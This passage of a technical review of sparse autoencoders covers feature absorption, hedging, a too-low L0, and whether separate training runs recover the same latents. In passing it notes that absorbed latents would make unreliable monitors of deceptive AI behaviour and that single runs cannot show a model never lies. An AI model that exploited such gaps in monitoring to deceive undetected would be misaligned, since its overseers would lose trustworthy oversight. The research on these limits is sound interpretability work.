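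The "French legal text" example in the first section showed that merging two features into one latent can lower the penalty. If two features have orthogonal directions and are both present at strength 1, the values of two separate latents add up to 2, while a merged latent has a value of √2 (about 1.41). Merging therefore halves L0 and lowers L1, the sum of the values, by 29 per cent, and the reconstruction is perfect either way.

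For the coloured shapes in the previous section, the same calculation gives these totals if every colour and shape has strength 1.

| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and one per shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Merging requires many more latents as the number of colours and shapes grows. Ten of each take 20 separate latents or 100 merged ones. The merged dictionary also fails when a colour appears without a shape. With three shapes, its best reconstruction of plain blue activates the three blue latents weakly and leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained.

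A large SAE has room for both separate and merged latents. If λ is 0.1, adding a merged latent for a pair that already has separate latents lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair occurs. Adding a latent for a feature that the dictionary lacks lowers it by about 0.9 each time the feature occurs. The merged latent therefore reduces the loss more only if the pair is at least 15 times as common as the missing feature. Small dictionaries still lack common features, but the missing features become rarer as dictionaries grow, so composition should get worse. This fits the finding that meta-SAEs split latents from large dictionaries into recognisable parts.

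In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) cite an early toy experiment on composition. Each input contained one of two x features and one of two y features. A tiny network stored them in a plane, with the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on this plane mostly learned the diagonals, which represent pairs of one x and one y feature, instead of the axes.

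Critics objected that the data did not favour the axes. In one version of the experiment, the x and y features always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal and the SAEs found the only directions in the data. The experimenter accepted this objection.

In another version the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. The objection is weaker here because the activations fill a square whose axes stand out statistically. Position along one axis is independent of position along the other, which isn't true of the diagonals. But the latents' values add up to 1 on average when they align with the axes and 0.94 when they align with the diagonals, so the L1 penalty still selects the pairs. We can't determine from the loss whether a model itself uses the pairs or their parts.

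### How a general latent acquires exceptions

A related problem arises when one feature never occurs without another. Every token that spells "short" starts with S, but many other tokens do too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call "starts with S" the parent feature and "short" the child. An SAE with a latent for each feature would activate both on "short". It can activate only one by adding the S direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and keeping the S latent inactive on that token.

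They prove that this lowers the loss. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the child's, orthogonal and of length 1. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The parent latent has the encoder direction $\mathbf{f}_1-\delta\mathbf{f}_2$ and the decoder direction $\mathbf{f}_1$.
- The child latent has the encoder direction $\mathbf{f}_2$ and the decoder direction $\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\mathbf{f}_1$.

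When both features are present, the parent latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1+(\mathbf{f}_2+\delta\,\mathbf{f}_1)=\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The average sum of the two values is $p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{parent only}}$, so it falls as $\delta$ rises. If both features are present on 5 per cent of inputs and the parent alone on 20 per cent, full absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25.

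The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which slightly overstates the benefit of absorption in SAEs with fixed lengths. With a fixed length, the child's value has to rise to 1.41, and the sum still falls, but only to 0.27.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption in simulations with four features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still recovered the two independent features. BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty but also showed absorption, because when one latent does not activate, another can activate in its place.

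Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, its latent activated at 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, and did not activate when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

### Testing absorption with first letters

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues chose a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by solved examples. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token, then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

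In one SAE at layer 3, a latent fires on most tokens that start with S, detecting them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", which the model can spell and a probe for initial S classifies correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

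When the model processed "short", ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other active latent. Ablating this latent no longer had a significant effect after the probe's direction was removed from it. The model had therefore been getting the letter from the absorbed component.

To measure absorption across many SAEs, they count a token as a case if it passes these tests:

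- The probe identifies the letter correctly, but all the main latents for that letter are silent. (There can be several, such as one for capital L and one for lower-case l.)
- The latent whose removal most reduces the model's preference for the correct letter has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
- Its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1 logit.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2 small, even the best ordinary SAE had a rate of 21 per cent.

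The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has already moved information about the letter to the position where it will answer.

Absorption makes the general latent an unreliable detector, even though it doesn't remove information from the reconstruction. Someone who examines only the texts that activate a latent most will never see what it misses. This would be a serious problem for anyone using a latent to watch for deceptive behaviour, for example.

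### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption because it has fewer specific latents, but its latents can mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features. Ideally, each latent would represent only one feature, but the reconstruction error is lower if it also includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent.

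One of the simplest cases has a single latent and two orthogonal features, a parent and a child. The parent appears alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with the child on 10 per cent. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child, which gives an average squared error of 0.100. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards the child adds a small error when the parent is alone but reduces the error when both are present, and the average falls to 0.070. This calculation leaves out biases and the L1 penalty. A stronger penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilt never makes the latent fire more often.

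Anti-correlated features also cause hedging. The latent for the first feature acquires a negative component of the missing feature, which has no latent of its own. If the features are positively correlated but can also occur separately, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, so the lack of a second latent caused the hedging.

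To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the new latents. If the old latents' decoder directions had included parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features have their own latents. The hedging score is how far the old directions differ from the copy's along the new latents' directions, minus the same measurement for random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the score fell as dictionaries grew. It was much higher with 4,096 or fewer latents than in larger dictionaries, but was still above zero at 65,536.

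Chanin and colleagues also tried adding a single latent, which came to respond to stylesheet files in HTML. The old latent that changed most in the expected way responded to "rel", an attribute used in links to such files. They tested hedging only on models with up to about 2 billion parameters, but it probably occurs in larger ones too, since even Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary lacked latents for many concepts.

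### The effect of a wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of latents active per input, as a trade-off: lowering it makes the latents easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present per input, and that SAEs learn the wrong latents if L0 is set below it.

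In a simulation with 50 orthogonal, randomly correlated features, an average of 11 were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. As in hedging, when a latent can fire but the latents that usually fire with it can't, including part of their directions in its own recovers some of the missing reconstruction.

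Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the correct L0, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training would move an SAE away from it even if the SAE started there. This is also a problem for the usual plots of reconstruction error against sparsity, which would rank the true dictionary below a mixed one.

An L0 that is too high also produces mixtures, though many latents remain correct. Starting training with an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 recovered the true features, while starting at 2 and raising it left many latents wrong.

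| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the objective responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error under a limit on active latents |
| Shortage | None needed | Too few latents | Too few active latents |
| Relationship between features | One implies the other, exactly or nearly | Positive or negative correlation | Positive or negative correlation |
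| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better | Doesn't remove the cause |

Nobody knows the correct L0 for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions as a guide. Mixtures that share components point in similar directions, which raises this average. In the simulation, the average was lowest at the correct L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers at about that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

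The evidence does not yet establish 200 as the right L0. The curve for Gemma has a long, nearly flat section, so it is more useful for ruling out very low values than for finding an exact optimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter experiments on the same model, the cleanest latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The guide also treats overlap between directions as a sign of error, although related features such as neighbouring months do overlap.

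### What theory adds

These results rely on particular simulations and pairs of features. Two theoretical papers address the more general question of when an SAE can recover the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that features are independent and equally likely to be absent, and that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Its SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, has no biases or L1 penalty, and has at least as many latents as features.

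Under these assumptions, the true directions are an optimal solution, but the latents' values can still be wrong. For example, three features might have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. The second and third partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents' values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No encoder could distinguish the true strengths from these values using the activation alone, because both would produce the same activation.

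In another example, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart and the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's values are 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two features. The encoder is partly responsible this time, because values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly. Cui and colleagues prove that both problems disappear as features become extremely sparse, because two features are then rarely present together. They assume that features are independent, which excludes the correlations that cause absorption and hedging, so real SAEs face those problems as well.

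In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) cover SAEs, crosscoders and transcoders (which predict a model component's output from its input). They assume sparse, linear features with non-negative strengths, and leave out bias terms. For very sparse features, they approximate the loss by treating each feature as if it appeared alone.

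This loss is piecewise biconvex. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, the loss is convex in either the encoder weights or the decoder weights when the other set is fixed. Training both together can still stop at a bad solution.

The smallest example from Tang and colleagues has two orthogonal features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and has decoder weights (½, ½), while the other is dead. Each feature has a squared error of ½. Adjusting either the encoder or the decoder alone, without changing which latents fire, doesn't reduce the error, although a perfect solution exists. This may help explain why reviving dead latents during training is useful. Tang and colleagues also show that absorption can be this kind of stopping point.

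They also show that an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero loss without recovering a single true feature, by building each one from several latents. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' proof of a unique solution, which requires equal numbers of latents and features and shared encoder and decoder weights. Under Tang and colleagues' approximation, allowing only one active latent at a time would also exclude these solutions, since each feature would have to lie along a single decoder direction. But real activations contain many features at once, so this limit would cause the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

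### Nested dictionaries

The best-developed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of increasing sizes $\mathcal{M}$ and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own for every size $m$ in the series:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss has a further term to prevent dead latents.) Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the smallest dictionary cannot represent the letter, and its error rises. The S latent therefore has to keep firing on "short".

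On simulated data with a hierarchy of features, an ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions, and they were better at detecting and removing concepts. Their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other SAEs got worse. They reconstructed activations slightly less accurately, however.

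Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging, because their inner dictionaries are small SAEs whose latents tend to mix in features that only the outer dictionaries can represent separately. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds part of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave each dictionary's loss an adjustable weight to make the two errors cancel.

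In a simulation with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma, the researchers trained five nested dictionaries ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents, giving each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This setup beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including classification with few latents, and absorption stayed low. But higher inner weights did better on a test of removing misleading associations, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

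Nesting doesn't make the dictionary unique either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested SAEs may not learn the same useful latents across training runs or L0 settings.

### Changing the encoder or the loss

Another way to handle hierarchy is to choose latents one at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with matching pursuit, which picks the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. A specific latent can then represent what a general one has left over. Encoding takes longer because the steps run in sequence. Matching pursuit alone also doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. If the dictionary contains a latent for "short" that includes the S direction, matching pursuit will pick that latent first, leaving nothing for the S latent to represent.

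A design by Lee and colleagues uses orthogonality to choose L0 separately for each input. If the active features are nearly orthogonal, the squares of their strengths should add up to the squared length of the activation, so the encoder adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. In the French contract example, 4² + 3² = 5², so the legal and French latents account for the whole activation. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the resulting L0 is much higher than most researchers consider practical. The rule also becomes less accurate when the active features overlap.

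Cui and colleagues change the reconstruction loss to give less weight to the activation dimensions that mix the most features. They report more interpretable latents, but the method requires an estimate of how mixed each dimension is. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which fixes some latents to known feature directions. It improved feature recovery in their synthetic tests and on real activations, but researchers must already know some of the features they want the SAE to find.

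## Different training runs and the conditions for a unique decomposition

SAE training starts from random weights. If a model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs with the same dictionary size, data and settings should learn the same latents from different starting weights. This should be an easier test to pass than agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, because both SAEs have the same task.

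### Matching the latents of two runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one block of neurons in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run doesn't correspond to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, and call the rest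 orphans.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The cosine similarities clustered at high and low values, so most latents had either a close counterpart or nothing similar.

The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

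Many orphans fire on a recognisable pattern. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it fires. Its partner in the other run has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and fires on word fragments, often in languages other than English. Someone with only the second SAE could easily miss the first latent's pattern.

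The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, which they attribute to the many local optima in the loss where training can stop. They also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. This fits Leask and colleagues' finding that only about 6 per cent of latents in their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 lacked a close match.

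### Why studies report such different figures

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be much more consistent than this, and that researchers should report consistency routinely. They measure it as

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are the decoder directions of two SAEs with $m$ latents each, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

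The 0.80 is an average cosine, so it can't be compared directly with the 42 per cent, which is a share of latents. If 60 per cent of the pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.55, the average is 0.80 and 60 per cent of latents pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, they all pass. In Song and colleagues' data, about 83 per cent of pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used a similar average in *Archetypal SAE* and got only about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2. As a first approximation, they read this as half the concepts surviving a change of seed and new, orthogonal ones replacing the other half. An average of 0.5 could equally mean that every direction moved by 60 degrees.

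In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it doesn't compare encoders.

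| Study | SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Share of latents that match on both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | Average decoder cosine | about 0.5 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Average share of runs in which a latent reappears | 75% |

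The SAEs also differ. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each architecture and reported the one with the highest consistency across three runs, so 0.80 is close to a best case. Their dictionary was half the size of Paulo and Belrose's for the same model. The mix of common and rare latents also affects consistency. In their TopK SAE, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times.

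The studies disagree about which architecture is more consistent. Song and colleagues got their highest scores from TopK and BatchTopK, while Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU more consistent than TopK, as Paulo and Belrose had earlier. Only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE with 62 active latents, but it reconstructed 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE with 64. Different models, layers and tuning may explain the conflict, but none of these comparisons isolates the cause.

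### More data and different data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how much data an SAE needs before its latents stabilize. They trained SAEs on up to 50 million tokens and matched their latents to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the share of latents that matched on Gemma 2 2B.

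| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another run would produce the same latents. Weakly matched latents can also have unrelated meanings. In one pair with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. A second SAE trained on 500 million tokens might not fully match the reference either, so 100 per cent isn't the right benchmark for these shares.

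Longer training doesn't seem to remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

The content of the training data affects stability, as does the amount. Fel and colleagues saw about as much instability when they altered 5 or 10 per cent of the dataset as when they changed the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which SAEs trained on text written by the language model agreed better across seeds. Cho and colleagues suggest that the text ordinarily used to train SAEs can include material unlike anything the language model learned from.

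### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere in activation space. The archetypal SAE that Fel and colleagues propose requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$\mathbf{D}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{A}$$

The rows of $\mathbf{A}$ are activations, the rows of $\mathbf{D}$ are decoder directions, and each row of $\mathbf{W}$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every direction therefore lies in the convex hull of the activations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A relaxed version lets directions lie slightly outside the hull. Fel and colleagues report that their method is about as stable as older forms of dictionary learning, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as ordinary SAEs do.

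However, the constraint can exclude a correct direction. Suppose every activation in a dataset combines legal language and French, each with a strength between 1 and 3. No weighted average of these activations points along legal language alone. The nearest direction has a strength of 3 for legal language and 1 for French, which is 18 degrees away. The relaxed version could correct some of this error. Stability that comes from a constraint is also weak evidence that the model uses the resulting directions, since a dictionary fixed in advance would be perfectly stable.

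### Whether a dictionary allows only one sparse code

Two SAEs can decompose the same activation differently because they have different dictionaries, or because they use different latents from the same dictionary. The values of the active latents are called the sparse code. Long before SAEs existed, mathematicians studied when such a code is unique.

The classical condition uses the coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If

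$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

then no activation has two different exact reconstructions with at most $k$ active latents each. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem about capturing a manifold uses the same limit.

To see why it holds, suppose an activation has two such reconstructions. Their difference is a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. Let $c$ be the size of its largest coefficient. The other directions, at most $2k-1$ of them, must cancel the term with that coefficient, and each can cancel at most $\mu c$ of it. Hence $(2k-1)\mu$ would have to be at least 1, which contradicts the condition.

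Large dictionaries can't meet this condition at the usual levels of sparsity. The coherence of $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions is always at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

which is known as the Welch bound. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries. For 16,384 latents the bound is about 0.0193, so the guarantee ends at 26 active latents, where $1/(2k-1)$ is 0.0196. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs of this size have 80 or 160 active. Even 26 assumes that the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. One pair with a cosine of 0.5 is enough to reduce the guarantee to a single active latent.

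A dictionary can fail this test and still have unique codes, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact requirement, called the spark condition, is that every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. Any 2,304 random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are almost certain to be independent, so a random dictionary would have unique exact codes with up to 1,152 active latents.

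But SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and approximate codes are much easier to confuse with one another. If two directions are 10 degrees apart, using one in place of the other loses only 3 per cent of that latent's squared contribution. This would add little to the error of an SAE that already leaves a sixth of the squared length unexplained.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The French contract from the first section, with activation (4, 3, 0), shows how this can happen. Suppose the dictionary also contains the directions (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0.45, 0.89, 0). One encoder could give the legal latent a value of 4 and the French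 latent a value of 3. Another could give the two new latents values of about 3.73 and 1.49. Both encoders use two latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly.

However, the proof uses an extreme dictionary whose directions all lie in a subspace with only $k$ dimensions, which isn't true of trained dictionaries. The theorem shows that unstable codes are possible, but not how common they are.

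### Whether the data allow only one dictionary

Learning the dictionary adds another source of ambiguity. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for the ideal case. Suppose two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reconstruct the same activations exactly with at most $k$ active latents. If the activations include a suitable set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, the dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scaling of their directions.

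For 16 latents with 3 active, the formula gives 940,800 examples. In a simulation of this size, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples, so the theorem requires more than necessary. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the formula gives more than $10^{190}$ examples. The theorem therefore can't explain any consistency found in practice, especially as real SAEs never reach zero error.

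The number of latents also has to match the number of features. In another simulation with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with one another. With spare latents, each run can represent the same features several times in slightly different ways. When there were 800 features and only 80 latents, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose a matching number of latents.

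More data alone cannot solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of a dataset and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the dataset grows, but only if training finds a best solution and all the best solutions have the same latents. The second condition assumes that the decomposition is unique, which is the point in question.

### Conditions for near-uniqueness

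Nelson and colleagues look for conditions that SAEs could realistically meet. They take the latents that are active on either of two independently chosen activations, and require that for any values $\mathbf{z}$ of these latents

$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2\le\lVert\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{D}$ contains the decoder directions. This means that the latents can't nearly cancel one another out. The classical version applies to every possible combination of latents, which makes it impractical to check. Theirs covers only combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate it by sampling.

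Their theorem needs some further conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low on almost every activation.
- For every latent, two activations sometimes have that latent in common and no other. Any two latents also sometimes occur on separate activations that have no latents in common.
- The values of the active latents vary freely enough.

Two SAEs that meet all these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues began to check the proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original condition on the values was too weak and replaced it.

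The condition about shared latents can exclude a correct dictionary. If the "short" latent and the S latent from the previous section both fire correctly, any two tokens that activate the "short" latent also share the S latent, so the condition fails. With absorption, the S latent doesn't fire on those tokens, which removes this obstacle. The theorem can therefore apply to a dictionary with absorption even when it doesn't apply to the correct one.

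Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK SAE one change at a time to bring it closer to these conditions. First they allowed latents to have negative values, which removes the need for pairs of opposite directions. Then they added a penalty on overlap between active latents. Finally they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

On artificial data generated from a true dictionary of 4,096 random directions, the changes raised the overlap between the active latents of two runs (the number in common divided by the number active in either) from 0.11 to 0.997. The results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active, were less clear.

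| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents, so they often disagree about an activation even though their dictionaries look similar. Allowing negative values raises this to about 31. The penalty, which should bring the SAE closer to the theorem's conditions, lowered the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on DINOv2. The best reconstruction came with the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training stops at poor solutions and say their dictionaries may also be too small. The artificial data were also sparse sums of fixed directions,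 which real activations may not be.

### Different axes for the same subspace

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries disagree because they cover the same manifold differently. If so, we should also expect disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. Two SAEs could disagree about every latent and still describe the same manifold.

For example, suppose a feature fills three dimensions. One SAE covers it with six latents, one in each direction along the three coordinate axes. Another uses the directions (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 and their opposites. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly with at most three active latents. The largest cosine between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is 0.67, so a study with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matching latents. If the feature is a circle and each SAE covers it with four latents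 in the same way, the two sets of directions can be at most 45 degrees apart. Even then the cosine is 0.71, so every latent would count as a match.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 separate features in nearly every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs, although different runs found fairly similar planes.

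In GPT-2, the unstable latents' directions also occupied a similar part of the space in every run. These latents mattered less individually, since removing four times as many of them as stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. They also fired less often than stable latents, and their descriptions mentioned word fragments more than three times as often.

This supports the explanation, but the unstable directions effectively span a large part of the space, about 60 per cent of the dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. A weekday circle needs two dimensions and the character-count curve about six, so either the unstable latents belong to many such shapes or some of them have another cause. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent comes from a choice of axes.

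Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less across training runs, which is also hard to explain by tiling. If tiling caused most of the disagreement, larger dictionaries might be expected to agree better, because more latents should tile a manifold more finely, leaving latents from different runs closer together. For example, with two sets of 24 evenly spaced latents on a circle, every latent in one set is within 7.5 degrees of a latent in the other. The extra latents in larger dictionaries may instead represent rare patterns that each run selects differently.

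### When a unique answer matters

Many uses of SAEs don't need a unique decomposition. If a particular latent has been tested and reliably detects toxic text, it is useful even if no other training run would produce it. Someone studying how a model represents the days of the week needs different runs to recover the same circle, but the runs can use different directions to cover it.

Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be correct. This follows if each latent is supposed to be one of the model's own units, but not if the latents are coordinates, because two sets of axes can describe the same space correctly.

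Claims about what a model lacks are much harder to establish. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for instance, that it "will never lie". A single run can't support such a claim if about a third of its latents are missing from eight other runs, since those runs presumably contain latents missing from the first.

Combining runs helps with some of this. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, kept the ones that recurred most often and retrained them briefly. The new dictionary was the same size as the originals and reconstructed activations almost as well. But selecting for recurrence removes the rare latents that someone checking for an unusual behaviour may most need.

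Song and colleagues also point out that if every run produces different latents, researchers have to relabel them each time, and explanations built from them are hard to reproduce. They accept single runs for exploration but want evidence of stability for scientific and safety claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition.

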